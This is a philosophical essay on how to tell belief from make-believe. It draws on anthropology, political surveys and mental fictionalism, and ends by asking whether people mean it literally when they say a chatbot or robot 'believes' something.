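The anthropologist Dan Sperber proposed that people can believe a statement without fully grasping what it means. He worked among the Dorze of southern Ethiopia, who told him that leopards are Christian and keep the fasts of the Ethiopian Orthodox Church. Yet the Dorze guarded their livestock just as carefully on Wednesdays and Fridays, which are fast days, as on other days.

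On Sperber's account, such a person firmly believes something like "what the elders say about leopards is true". The statement about leopards is part of that belief, but its meaning is only partly fixed in her mind. She can sincerely believe that the elders are right yet draw few conclusions from what they say, because she does not know which conclusions follow. Levy gives a similar account of lay Catholics and the Trinity, the doctrine that God is three persons in one. They leave it to priests and theologians to say what the doctrine means and implies.

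The indeterminacy test can mislead here, because a Catholic who shrugs when asked how three persons can be one God may look like a reader who shrugs when asked how many hairs Sherlock Holmes has. But the reader thinks there is nothing to know, whereas the Catholic probably thinks that a theologian knows, or at least that God does. The observer should therefore ask whether anyone could know the answer. If the Catholic sends her to a priest, she has found a gap in his understanding but no evidence that he thinks God is fictional.

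Sperber's proposal cannot explain every failure to act. The Dorze could hardly have misunderstood the idea that leopards don't eat meat on Fridays. They may have been unsure that it was true, thought that some leopards are bad Christians, or never connected the idea with guarding their goats. An observer could find out more by asking a herdsman why he was guarding his goats on a fast day.

### The gardener and the dragon

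In *Theology and Falsification* (1950), the philosopher Antony Flew retold a story by John Wisdom about two explorers who find a jungle clearing where flowers and weeds grow. One says a gardener must tend it, and the other disagrees. They keep watch and see nobody. They put up an electric fence and patrol it with bloodhounds, but no one cries out and the dogs never bark. The first explorer says the gardener is invisible, cannot feel shocks and has no scent. The other finally asks how this gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from no gardener at all.

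Flew was asking whether the explorer's claim still meant anything after so many qualifications. The story counts less against the explorer if the question is whether he believes the claim. He agreed to the watch and the fence, apparently expecting them to reveal somebody, and he made his excuses after each test had failed. By the refutation test he behaves like a believer, though a dogmatic one.

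In Carl Sagan's version, from *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995), a man says that a fire-breathing dragon lives in his garage. When a visitor sees only a ladder and some paint cans, the man explains that the dragon is invisible. The visitor suggests spreading flour on the floor to catch its footprints, but the man says that the dragon floats. He also says that its fire gives off no heat and that paint will not stick to it.

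Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, drew attention to the timing of these replies in *Belief in Belief* (2007). When the visitor proposes to throw flour into the air to reveal the dragon's outline, the owner says that flour passes through it, before any has been thrown. To know that he will need this excuse, he must already expect the flour to fall as it would in an empty garage. So some part of his mind contains an accurate picture of the garage, whatever he says about dragons.

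Yudkowsky does not conclude that the man is lying, because the man may think it is good or proper to believe in the dragon and mistake this for believing in it. Dennett calls this belief in belief.

Price notes in another lecture, *The Dispositional Analysis*, that we can sometimes infer what a person believes from his surprise when it turns out to be false. The dragon's owner would not be surprised to see the flour settle on the floor. Levy observes that some people who say the Earth is flat do test the idea. In the documentary *Behind the Curve* (2018), a group of them use an expensive gyroscope to show that the Earth does not rotate. It registers a drift of 15 degrees an hour, as it should on a rotating Earth, and they start looking for an explanation. Their excuses are no better than the dragon owner's, but they came only after the test, which suggests that the group had expected a different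 result.

An excuse given in advance is not always suspicious. A physicist can predict that an ordinary camera will not detect neutrinos, because of what she thinks neutrinos are, and she can say what kind of detector will. A believer may have learned from earlier failures, or from a scripture that forbids testing God, that such experiments find nothing. Conspiracy theories include such excuses, since part of the theory is that the authorities will deny everything and plant false evidence.

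The argument therefore shows that the owner has an accurate belief about the test's result. Whether he also believes in the dragon depends on why he expects that result. The observer could ask him which test the dragon would pass, or check whether he keeps anything flammable in the garage.

### Rumours as a game

Political rumours are often much easier to understand than the Trinity. The Pizzagate rumour, that senior Democrats were abusing children in a Washington pizza restaurant, spread online in 2016. As Levy says, anyone who sincerely believed this had an obvious reason to try to free the children. Most people who repeated the rumour made no such attempt, but one man drove to the restaurant with a rifle, searched it, found no children and gave himself up. He acted on the rumour and then responded to what he saw, as a believer would.

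Levy thinks some of them were playing without knowing it. He calls the result a "shmelief", a state that someone sincerely reports as a belief although it began in imaginative play. Followers of QAnon, a later and larger conspiracy theory, solved puzzles, wore costumes and cast their own side as heroes. People who suspected a plot behind Covid rearranged the names of the variants to spell "media control" and treated the result as evidence, which looks more like a word game than an inquiry. Levy suggests that players can become so absorbed that they forget they are playing.

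This conflicts with accounts on which pretending is always deliberate, and Levy has to explain why people who reflect on a shmelief don't realise they are pretending. He answers that a shmelief has ordinary beliefs at its core. When someone who says that a vaccine is designed to kill people asks herself whether she really thinks so, she recalls that drug companies make large profits and have manipulated trials. She is satisfied that this is true and returns to the more exciting claim. An observer who challenges her should therefore check which claim she is defending.

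Levy allows that some conspiracy theorists do believe what they say, and that others are joking or being deliberately provocative. He also thinks shmeliefs can be harmful, and he counts some of the people who stormed the US Capitol in 2021 among the shmelievers. This makes it hard to tell shmelief from belief by whether people make sacrifices to act on it.

### Paying for correct answers

Many people reveal their political beliefs only in surveys, where a wrong answer has no penalty. A Republican who says that the economy did badly under a Democratic president may believe it, or he may say it only to support his party. John Bullock and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, tried to separate the two by paying some respondents for correct answers. Small payments reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. Also paying a smaller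 amount for answering "don't know" reduced the gap by about 80 per cent.

The second result suggests that many respondents had no belief either way. Levy notes that people often make up an answer on the spot. Someone who has never heard the claim that Hillary Clinton gave uranium to Russia may, when asked about it, just consider whether it sounds like something she would do. That person is neither reporting an established belief nor pretending.

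Payment gives a respondent a reason to stop cheering, which none of the three tests does. It gives her no evidence about the economy, whereas the refutation test presents evidence and so may change a believer's mind. She can also stop without admitting to anyone that she was cheering.

Levy objects that paid respondents may give the answer they think the experimenter regards as true. A creationist who wanted the money could answer that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old without believing it, so the payment would have replaced a sincere answer with an insincere one. An unchanged answer isn't conclusive either, since a dollar or two may matter less to someone than loyalty to her party.

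Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks avoided this problem by asking about something respondents could see. Just after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, when the size of the crowd was in dispute, they showed Americans two unlabelled photographs, one of Trump's inauguration and one of Barack Obama's in 2009. The crowd in Obama's was plainly larger. They asked some respondents which photograph came from which inauguration, and asked others only which one showed more people.

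| Wrong answers | Trump voters | Clinton voters | Non-voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which photograph is from which inauguration? | 41% | 8% | 21% |
| Which photograph shows more people? | 15% | 2% | 3% |

A Trump voter who had heard and believed that Trump drew the larger crowd could sincerely get the first question wrong by picking the fuller photograph. A wrong answer to the second question is much harder to explain that way, because he could see the answer in the photographs. The difference of 12 or 13 percentage points between Trump voters and the others roughly measures how many gave an answer they could see was false. Levy, who published a replication with Robert Ross in 2023, regards the original result as extremely strong evidence of insincerity.

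Even so, 85 per cent of the Trump voters gave the correct answer. The question was also about a photograph, and people may be more sincere about rumours they cannot check by looking. For *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?* (2018), Adam Berinsky ran several experiments to discourage insincere answers about whether Obama was a Muslim and whether federal officials knew of the September 11 attacks in advance. The answers changed very little, and he concluded that most people who endorsed these rumours were sincere.

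The respondents who picked the emptier photograph were probably not trying to convince the researchers that it was fuller. That makes them more like people playing a game than liars, but a survey does not record what they wanted the researchers to think. Some may have been showing support for Trump, and others may have been making fun of the question.

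## Everyday talk about what people believe

An observer who concludes that a churchgoer believes in God, or that a child doesn't believe in the monster, is making the same kind of attribution people make all day when they say that Tom thinks the train leaves at 12.03 or that Ruth wants a new job. Mental fictionalists hold that this talk is useful even if nobody has any beliefs or desires. Some add that speakers are already making believe when they talk this way, which an observer can check with the three tests.

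### Beliefs as a useful fiction

Wilfrid Sellars imagined a society whose members could describe only behaviour that anyone can observe, including speech. In his story, a genius called Jones proposes a theory that people also have thoughts, inner episodes that resemble silent speech and explain what people do. In *Fictionalism and the folk*, Toon retells the story so that Jones offers a game instead of a theory. Players imagine that people have inner states that respond to what they see and produce what they do. For example, if a woman is looking at a cup in good light, players normally imagine that she has an inner belief that the cup is there.

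Toon thinks this game is useful in the way a metaphor is. Someone who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot pretends that Italy is a boot to say where the town is. Similarly, when Ruth says "John believes that planes can fly", she pretends that John has a certain state inside his head. In doing so, she claims that John is in whatever condition makes this pretence appropriate, and her claim can be plainly true.

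A map reference can replace the remark about the boot, but Ruth's claim is hard to make without the pretence. If John wants to go to Madrid, he might run for a plane, take a ferry and a train because he is scared of flying, or leaf wistfully through brochures because he thinks he can't afford the trip. Behaviourists tried to define the desire by listing such behaviour and failed, because what John does also depends on his other beliefs and desires. Toon compares this with calling clouds angry, since angry clouds may have nothing in common except that it is natural to call them angry.

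In *Mental Fictionalism*, Wallace (2007) instead treats "Joe believes there is beer in the fridge" as short for "In the fiction of everyday psychology, Joe believes there is beer in the fridge". Toon objects that someone who says that John wants a new job is talking about John, not about the contents of a theory.

To show that people already talk about beliefs as they talk about make-believe objects, Toon looks for the features Yablo listed. It would be silly to ask whether John's belief about planes is to the left or right of his desire to go to Madrid. People also have no settled view on whether believing that 3 is greater than 2 is the same belief as believing that 2 is less than 3. In place of the Oracle, Toon quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who imagined the headline "Scientists Prove Most Left-handers Incapable of Belief". Dennett thought nobody would ever say this, however unusual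 left-handers' brains turned out to be, because left-handers plainly behave in the ways we describe by talking about beliefs.

A simpler explanation of this evidence may be that people never thought of beliefs as objects in the head. If so, the headline is absurd because it misunderstands what a belief is, and Ruth's remark about John can be literally true. It would be just as silly to ask whether John's mortgage is to the left of his marriage, but he really has both. Drayson (2021), in *What we talk about when we talk about mental states*, makes a related point about the case for mental fictionalism. The usual arguments against beliefs apply only if beliefs are computational brain states with a particular structure. They don't count against other accounts, such as the view that believing something is having certain dispositions.

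Philosophers disagree about what people mean when they talk about beliefs. *Unreal Beliefs* (2025), an issue of Studia Semiotyczne about a book by Krzysztof Posłajko, reports his view that most people take beliefs to be separate inner states that cause behaviour. Annemarie Kalis thinks instead that someone who says Mary quit smoking because she believes it is bad for her health isn't making a deep claim about how minds work. If Kalis is right, Toon has wrongly attributed such a claim to ordinary speakers, and they don't need pretence to avoid making it.

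### What players would learn

In *Folk Stories*, Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2020) ask what the props in Toon's game are supposed to be. In the games Toon takes as his model, players learn about a real thing by seeing how it could represent something else. Someone who hears "look at that angry face" finds the right cloud by seeing which one would make a good picture of a face. A plumber who hears that one connector is male and another female can see how they fit together.

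It is hard to find a prop that plays this part in talk about beliefs. If the prop is the mind as it really is, Toon would have to explain what that is and how it could represent a belief. If the props are sentences that people utter, players should be learning about sentences, but someone who attributes a thought to John wants to know about John. Behaviour is the most likely candidate. But suppose a player sees a woman looking at a cup and imagines that she believes it is there. Bourne and Caddick Bourne can't see what this teaches him about her looking. They allow that the game may help him predict what she will do. But when a player predicts that a man who missed lunch will eat, he doesn't do so by noticing that a missed lunch could represent a desire for food.

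Ross, in *Mental Fictionalism*, offers a reply on Toon's behalf. Children who act out the scene from *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe* in which Edmund eats enchanted Turkish delight know what the sweets do to him, but nobody can explain how, except by saying that the sweets are magic. Perhaps people treat minds as magic too, and so can't explain why certain behaviour calls for a certain attribution. The example shows that a game can work without such explanations, but the children learn nothing about real Turkish delight, so it doesn't answer the question about what players learn.

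Ross nevertheless rejects mental fictionalism, for reasons that bear on the stipulation test. The children's rule that stumps count as bears couldn't turn out to be wrong, but people can discover that they have been attributing mental states badly. For example, whether elephants can feel sad doesn't depend only on what people now count as sadness, since studying elephants may give them good reason to revise that idea. People who attribute mental states therefore treat their rules as ones they could have got wrong.

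Ross also thinks that indeterminacy in make-believe differs from indeterminacy in talk about minds. No research will reveal a detail that a finished story leaves out, whereas better concepts and new findings may settle a question about a mind. She accepts that some borderline cases may never go away, and that players can fill a gap in an unfinished game. But filling the gap only changes the game, whereas a better concept of sadness improves on the old one.

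### Ali, Sofia and Maja

Crane and Farkas, in *Mental fact and mental fiction*, describe a question that further research might not settle. Ali and Sofia are about to emigrate and wonder whether their friend Maja would like to leave too. Ali thinks Maja wants to stay, although she is unhappy with several aspects of her life. Sofia thinks Maja wants to leave but is paralysed by anxiety about starting again and uprooting her family.

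When they ask Maja whether she wants to move abroad, she has to think. Ten years ago she would have said at once that she wanted to stay. But she is a doctor in a demoralised and underfunded health system, and the country's politics have been getting worse for years. She remembers feeling excited and slightly envious when she heard that her friends were moving. She has also been browsing job offers abroad, which she had assumed was idle curiosity. She concludes that she wants to live in another country.

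Crane and Farkas deny that Maja's answer shows Sofia was right all along, though it seems to. They think that before Maja considered the question, she had some dispositions typical of a person who wants to leave and others typical of a person who wants to stay, and that no further fact settled whether she wanted to leave. Ali and Sofia each leave out some of her dispositions, but each may explain and predict some of what she does. If they keep refining their accounts, one may prove better, but there doesn't have to be just one that is right.

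Maja's own answer is partly a decision. Thinking about the question strengthens some of her preferences and weakens others, and afterwards she remembers what she concluded. She can still be wrong about what she wants. Perhaps she has always been too impressed by Sofia's choices and has talked herself into thinking she wants to move. If so, the hypothesis that she doesn't want to move would explain her behaviour better.

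Although the example concerns a desire, Crane and Farkas take the same view of beliefs and other standing states, which people have even when they are asleep. They use the term "Worldview" for a person's whole unconscious orientation towards the world, which underlies her dispositions to think, feel and act. To attribute a belief is to make a simplified model of part of that Worldview, much as a scientist may treat a planet as if its mass were spread evenly, though no real planet is like that. Maja's Worldview is real, but it may contain nothing that matches the desire to leave.

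Some attributions of belief need very little simplification. Maja gives her name as "Maja" and would notice if someone in a playground called a child by that name, so her belief about her name is a good candidate for being real. But people sometimes fail to act on even their simplest beliefs. A hotel guest who has moved from the first floor to the seventh knows where his room is, yet may still press the button for the first floor in the lift.

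Eric Schwitzgebel similarly holds that believing something is having the right dispositions to act, think and feel. He calls people whose dispositions fit neither believing nor failing to believe "in-between" cases. Price's churchgoer, who is religious mainly on Sundays, may be one. If Maja was an in-between case before she reflected, Schwitzgebel would think it wrong either to say that she wanted to leave or to deny it flatly. Crane and Farkas think that someone can say she has the desire if he can offer a plausible model that includes it. Their policy is useful for explaining a single action, such as her reading job adverts. Schwitzgebel's is better for an observer reporting what Maja wants, because "her dispositions are mixed" is more informative than either friend's answer.

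In *The Relationship Between Conscious and Unconscious Intentionality*, Majeed distinguishes two ways in which an attribution can be indeterminate. A child who is learning the word "sister" applies it to her own sisters but doesn't realise that other people's sisters are sisters too. It is unclear whether she believes that Katy is her sister, but a longer description of what she understands would leave nothing out. This resembles the question of whether a man with thinning hair is bald. In other cases, two competing attributions fit everything the person does equally well, and no fact favours either. These cases are closer to the question of how many hairs Sherlock Holmes has, but nobody would infer that the person or her dispositions are fictional.

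Both cases differ from simply having no opinion. Wallace points out that most people have no belief about how many hairs a particular stranger has. If someone asks whether they believe the number is even, the answer is no.

### Models and stories

Crane and Farkas agree with fictionalists that many useful attributions are strictly false and that people should keep making them, but they prefer to compare attributions with models rather than stories. Models and stories both involve imagination and can include things that don't exist or even couldn't exist. Crane and Farkas briefly note that the two differ in what they are for and in when they may depart from the truth.

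They agree with the philosopher Ronald Giere that all scientific models are meant, directly or indirectly, to represent some part of the world. Evidence about that part of the world is therefore relevant to the model, and this relevance is what the refutation test tests for. If Maja turned down three good jobs abroad, Sofia would have to account for it, but a novelist doesn't have to account for anything when a critic points out that her heroine never lived.

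A modeller also introduces falsehoods only when she needs them. The real system may be too complicated to describe in full, an imaginary object may make a problem manageable, or she may not know all the facts and have to work from those she has. This limits what she can stipulate. If she stipulates that a planet's mass is evenly spread, her colleagues can ask why she needs the assumption and reject it if she could easily do without it.

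Storytellers can also depart from the truth to entertain, create something beautiful or make an ethical point. Maja can't properly decide that she wants to emigrate on the grounds that this would make a more gripping or edifying story. Crane and Farkas warn that she could easily deceive herself if she tried to understand herself that way. Such reasons can therefore justify a storyteller's stipulation but not an attribution.

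Storytellers aren't free to write anything they like. If a novelist gave three sisters in eighteenth-century England ambitions to become a doctor, a scientist and an explorer, and made all their family and friends supportive, readers could reasonably object. The difference is that even when readers accept a novelist's departure from the facts, her reason for it wasn't that she had no better way to describe them.

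Despite these differences, models and stories give similar results on the indeterminacy test. For example, it makes no sense to ask how high the mountains are on a perfectly smooth model planet, even though the real planet has mountains.

Modelling is therefore a third possibility besides belief and make-believe, and an observer could easily mistake it for make-believe. A physicist who is told that no planet has evenly spread mass agrees at once and carries on, as a pretender would. But she may change her assumption about the planet's mass if a satellite drifts from the orbit she predicted. The children in the field will correct a player who miscounts the stumps, but they won't stop treating stumps as bears just because stumps don't growl. So the observer should ask whether evidence can change the rules, as well as the claims people make under them.

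By this standard, everyday talk about beliefs is more like modelling than like the children's game. The contrast with Toon's kind of make-believe is less sharp, because people would presumably stop calling Italy a boot if they found out it was round. Many philosophers also regard scientific models as a kind of fiction, and Crane and Farkas admit that whether to use the word is largely a matter of terminology. They prefer to avoid "fiction" partly because facing one's real motives is hard, and hearing that people "just make this stuff up" doesn't help.

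### Dennett and the centre of gravity

Dennett also held that people attribute beliefs in order to interpret one another. Taking what he called the intentional stance towards something means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicting its behaviour on that basis. He held that being a believer is nothing more than behaving in ways this strategy reliably predicts. This seems to imply that thermostats and plants have beliefs, which Wallace finds counterintuitive. Everyday psychology doesn't attribute beliefs to them, so her fictionalist can't say that they have beliefs even within the fiction.

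According to Toon, Dennett rejected the label "fictionalism" because he took it to mean that statements about beliefs are useful falsehoods. He thought such statements could be true, though one has to take their truth "with a grain of salt". He compared beliefs with centres of gravity. A loaded ship has a centre of gravity, but searching that spot would not turn up an extra object.

Toon thinks that pretence explains how such statements can be true. On his account, a naval architect makes a true claim about how a ship's mass is distributed by pretending that all of it is at one point. The tests don't support this. If the architect hears that the crew has moved the cargo, she recalculates. She can't stipulate where the centre of gravity is, and she thinks that a precise question about its height has an answer. It would be silly to ask her what colour it is, but only because a point has no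 colour. She seems to believe that the ship has a centre of gravity, rather than pretend that it does.

Dennett also insisted that the patterns people describe when they talk about beliefs are real. Martians who knew all the physics but never took the intentional stance would miss them. Ross prefers this view to fictionalism. She suggests that parents may care for their children because they love them, because they have a biological drive, and because of chemical reactions in their brains. These explanations describe the same behaviour at different levels, and none makes the others false.

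### Whether mental fictionalism defeats itself

Pretending seems to involve mental states such as imagining something or believing that it is untrue. If nobody has mental states, it seems nobody can pretend, so talk about beliefs can't be a pretence. Eliminativists, who deny that beliefs exist and want to stop talking about them, face a similar objection. Critics argue that nobody can sincerely assert that there are no beliefs without believing it. The eliminativist Paul Churchland replied that the critics assume what is in dispute, since a future neuroscience might explain assertion without mentioning beliefs.

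Wallace thinks fictionalists can likewise reply that something happens in people's brains when we say they are pretending, and that "pretence" is just our current word for it. But Toon, in *Fictionalism and intentionality*, concedes that the objection is more serious for fictionalists. Eliminativists say only that there are no beliefs, whereas fictionalists also say that people should treat, or already treat, talk about beliefs as a fiction. Bourne and Caddick Bourne add that if "pretence" stands in for a future scientific description, fictionalists need to explain why "belief" doesn't too.

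Bourne and Caddick Bourne suggest that fictionalists could instead make their theory part of the fiction, just as some novels describe themselves as novels. It would then be true in the fiction of everyday psychology that everyday psychology is a fiction. This may be consistent, but being true in the fiction doesn't give anyone outside it a reason to think that real speakers are pretending.

Toon argues that pretending is a public activity with rules, like putting on a play, and need not involve any particular mental state. An actor at the end of a long tour of *An Inspector Calls* may be thinking about collecting his children from school while he delivers his lines. He may even agree with the Inspector's closing speech. He is still pretending to be the Inspector. So someone can pretend without imagining much at the time. But the actor presumably still believes that he is not the Inspector,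 which is the kind of belief Langland-Hassan's definition requires.

Toon can accept that the actor has this belief, because he now denies only that people have representations inside their heads. He allows that they have beliefs in the sense that their behaviour shows the right patterns, which makes his position less paradoxical and closer to Dennett's.

Crane and Farkas avoid the problem by applying their account only to standing states. When Ali attributes a desire to Maja, he has a conscious thought, and they consider conscious thoughts as real as headaches, so his thought exists whether or not anyone interprets him. They also take conscious thoughts to be more determinate than the states they describe, which Majeed questions. Crane's earlier defence of this claim seems to depend on people thinking in words, but a chess player planning a strategy or an artist considering a dab of paint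 may think without them. An indeterminate thought can still be real, so this doesn't bring back the objection that the theory defeats itself. But Ali may have had no precise view of what Maja wanted, and asking him to spell it out may lead him to form one, much as his question led her to form one.

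## What users mean when they say a chatbot believes something

A woman asks a chatbot about trains, then tells her husband, "It thinks the 9.40 is running late." A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language, and most now run on a language model, an AI system trained to predict text and usually trained further to answer as an assistant. The woman may be pretending, like the girl at the tea party who said that Teddy thought his tea was too hot, or she may mean it, as the uncle meant his remark about the girl. Either is possible whether or not chatbots have beliefs.

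### Make-believe with a chatbot

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that people who treat a chatbot as a speaker are usually making believe. Some theories of meaning require a speaker's words to have the right causal connection to the things they refer to. Others require the speaker to intend to communicate something, or to follow a convention that she could have broken. Mallory holds that chatbots meet none of these conditions, so what they produce is literally meaningless. The claim covers only the systems of 2023 and might not hold for later ones.

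People nevertheless ask chatbots questions and act sensibly on the answers. Mallory explains this by treating the text as a prop in a game of make-believe. When words appear on the screen, the user is to imagine that a character has said something, and the words have a meaning within the game even if nobody intended them. Similarly, in an example of Walton's, people can enjoy a story about three bears that cracks in a rock happen to spell out.

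Such a game can also teach people about the real world, as calling Italy a boot helps someone find Crotone. Mallory's simplest case is a pocket calculator, which has no intentions and doesn't know what numerals stand for. People pretend to ask it questions, and they learn from its "answers" because the marks on the display reliably match what they would write if they did the sum correctly. Friends can play a similar game with a Ouija board, but they learn nothing because its messages aren't connected to the facts. How much people can learn from a chatbot depends on how its makers built it and what text they trained it on.

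The calculator example makes this a less convincing description of users. An accountant who reads 42 off the display relies on a connection between the display and the sum, as she would with a thermometer, and she needn't imagine that anybody has spoken. Azzouni complained that some theories count things as pretence too easily, and that seems fair here too. The woman with the train may only want a short way to report what the screen shows. If so, she is like Eklund's partygoer, who doesn't care whether the happy man's glass really contains water.

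Mallory's main example of a user's attitude comes from the 1960s, when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that could play a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with ELIZA she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum concluded that even a simple program could produce delusional thinking in normal people. Mallory instead compares her to a theatregoer who cries when a character dies. If she had taken the program for an intelligent being, she would presumably have thought she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about switching it off at night.

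Asking what else Weizenbaum's secretary would have believed and done is sensible, but her request that he leave the room fits both belief and make-believe, and Mallory concedes that Weizenbaum was there to see her. Mallory also argues that people in general either believe they are dealing with agents, which would be mass delusion, or make believe that they are. This leaves out people who don't care whether chatbots think, and people who say that chatbots think and are right. Mallory accepts that some users are mistaken, such as someone who argues on Twitter with a program they take for a person.

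Users may be at risk even if most of them are only playing. Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, consider chatbots that detect and imitate emotion, which critics fear will leave people dependent, exploited or deluded. They conclude that treating these conversations as make-believe offers some insight but does not resolve the ethical concerns. Voinea, Register and colleagues, in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), recall the reports of suicides among young men after Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, although Werther was a fictional character. A user can likewise come to harm without believing anything false about a chatbot, so the harm doesn't show what she believed.

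### Robots as depictions

Researchers have studied how people treat robots for longer than how they treat language models. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, ask why people talk to robots as if they were people or pets while knowing they are machines. They argue that people treat a robot as a depiction, like a statue or a puppet. A visitor looking at Michelangelo's *David* can think about a block of marble, a statue of a man, or David preparing to fight Goliath. The owner of an Aibo, Sony's robot dog, can likewise think about a machine, a model of a dog, or the dog it depicts. The owner can therefore say "he's happy" about the depicted dog and "he needs charging" about the machine.

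People switch between these ways of thinking. In one recorded encounter, an English-speaking robot called Smooth brought water to three Danish adults and said "Cheers!" One woman raised her glass and answered "Cheers", then turned to her friends and spoke in Danish, which would have been rude in front of a real English-speaking waiter. Aibo owners on an online forum described their robots as pals or members of the family, yet 75 per cent of their posts also used words such as "toy", "battery" and "computer".

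Not everyone returns a robot's greeting. Clark and Fischer report that 78 per cent of people in the lobby of a Danish concert hall returned a greeting from the robot Smooth, but only 40 per cent of people in a laboratory returned one from a robotic wheelchair. Returning a greeting shows that someone is willing to join in, but it is weak evidence of belief, since a person who thinks the robot understands her and a person who is pretending will both say hello.

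In a study by Kahn and colleagues (2012), 90 children and teenagers aged 9 to 15 spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie and then answered 40 questions about it. Sixty per cent said that Robovie had feelings and 89 per cent said that a person could sell it, so at least 49 per cent said both. Clark and Fischer explain the two answers by saying that the character has the feelings and the machine is what can be sold. But people also say, and mean literally, that dogs have feelings and that breeders sell them.

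Several commentators doubt that depiction is needed to explain such behaviour. Tom Ziemke and Sam Thellman, replying to Clark and Fischer, imagine a pedestrian who wonders whether a driverless car has seen her. She attributes a mental state to the car to predict what it will do, and it is hard to say what the car would be depicting. The woman's remark about the train seems similar. In *Dancing robots*, Orgs and Cross object that people and robots perform social interactions rather than depict them, since Smooth really did deliver the water. Clark and Fischer can accept this example because they allow that a depicted character can do real things, such as kick a real ball.

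They have more trouble with the objection that people see robots as real social agents. They reply that if people only see something as a real agent, it isn't one. This changes the subject from what people think to what robots are. People who see a robot as a real agent may be mistaken rather than pretending, like a walker who mistakes a coil of rope for a snake.

Emotions might help settle what people think. *Fictional emotions and emotional reactions to social robots* (2023) points out that some people's feelings about robots move them to act, as fear of a real snake does but fear of a snake in a film usually doesn't. Clark answers that he sometimes shouts "Watch out!" at characters in crime films. *The Dorian Gray Refutation* objects, more basically, that the theory is too unspecific to test properly. That seems right about belief, because a defender can assign almost any remark to either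 the character or the machine. The theory shows how people could hold both attitudes without contradicting themselves, but it needs other evidence that they do.

### Taking users at their word

Users may also mean what they say and be right. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that people's ordinary habit of attributing beliefs to language models gives us some reason to attribute beliefs to them, though other evidence could override it. If you had written for years to a pen-pal who answered questions, made jokes and held consistent views, you would assume your pen-pal had a mind. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues would apply the same standard to a chatbot unless there is a special reason not to.

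Sceptics offer two such reasons. One is that models fail at tasks that ought to be easy for anything that understands them, such as counting the letter r in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model may receive the word in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than letter by letter, so its failure is more like poor eyesight than an inability to count. The other reason is that a model only predicts the next piece of text. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this could describe how a model works at one level, just as physics can in principle explain everything people do. They take the objection more seriously when a model produces reports of conscious experience, because training on people's descriptions of their own experiences would probably lead it to produce such reports whether or not it was conscious.

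Their argument relies on an undemanding account of belief, which they take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A belief in this sense, which they call an "F-belief", is an internal state that represents something and has the effects that beliefs have in everyday psychology. Human belief may involve more, such as self-awareness, but they think that an F-belief is still a genuine mental state and that models may have F-beliefs. The woman could then be right that the chatbot thinks the train is late without supposing that it is conscious.

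Grzankowski and colleagues also hold that we should take attributions to language models literally unless another interpretation is more plausible. Stanley made a similar presumption about arithmetic, and it is a sensible starting point. But the appeal to how people ordinarily talk depends on this presumption. If most users speak about chatbots as the girl speaks about Teddy, in make-believe, then the frequency of such talk is not evidence that chatbots have beliefs. We would first have to find out whether users mean such talk literally.

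*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) sets out the main positions on whether such talk is true and whether it is appropriate.

| View | Are attributions of belief to chatbots true? | Are they appropriate? |
|---|---|---|
| Mindless machines | No | No |
| Mere roleplay | No | Yes, as a useful way to understand and predict what a chatbot will do |
| Minimal cognitive agents | Some may be, in a limited sense | Yes, and people can mean them literally |

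The paper favours the last view, partly because everyday talk of belief depends little on how a thing works inside. We say that birds, aeroplanes and rockets all fly, although they do it differently, but we don't say that submarines swim. On this view, "believe" is more like "fly" than "swim", whereas words such as "nausea" are tied to particular bodily processes. Others think that even the characters users talk to are only projections in the user's mind, which Keeling and Street (2026) call illusionism.

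A user's attitude can differ from whichever of these views is correct. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* calls an attribution "unironic" if the speaker would sincerely endorse it on reflection, and "ironic" if she doesn't mean it literally. This is close to Joyce's idea that people show what they believe when they are thinking most critically. A user who unironically attributes beliefs to a mindless machine is mistaken. If the chatbot is a minimal agent, an ironic attribution may be true even though the user is only pretending.

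The paper also expresses doubt that people can remain ironic for long with companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner. These apps are designed to use "I", express emotion and build a relationship, so a user has to keep suppressing her normal social reactions, which a reader of a novel doesn't have to do. If this is right, a user's attitude may change during a long conversation, as it does for Ryle's child playing bears, so an observer would have to ask her more than once.

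### What surveys have found

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* describes two surveys. In one, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) explained consciousness to participants and asked them how likely it was that ChatGPT had conscious experiences. About two-thirds gave a probability above zero. The other, Global Dialogues (2025), questioned more than 3,000 people in seventy countries. About a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. Arabic speakers were much more sceptical of machine consciousness, and southern Europeans were more open to it.

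People answer a survey outside their conversations with the chatbot, so anyone who was only playing can say so. The Global Dialogues figure therefore suggests that many users have been sincere at least once. The two-thirds figure is weaker evidence, because it counts even people who put the probability at 5 per cent, and they think ChatGPT is almost certainly not conscious.

But both surveys asked about consciousness, and a person can think a chatbot has beliefs without thinking it has experiences. Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, adds that people may give incomplete or inaccurate reports of how they interpret robots. It would help to ask users whether a particular attribution, such as the woman's remark about the train, is literally true, and then check whether their behaviour fits their answer.

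### Telling users that a chatbot has no beliefs

Some users deny that their companions are real before anyone challenges them. Voinea and colleagues quote Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who set up ChatGPT to act as a boyfriend called Leo. "I don't actually believe he's real," she says, though she adds that his effects on her life are real. Someone who used a chatbot that imitated a dead man says, "I just wanted to pretend it was really him." Both give up the claim without needing evidence against it, as pretenders should under the refutation test.

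They give up the claim that the chatbot is a real boyfriend or the dead man himself. Ayrin could add, without contradicting herself, that ChatGPT knows what she does for a living. Her remark is good evidence that she is pretending about Leo, but we can't tell from it whether she thinks the program has beliefs.

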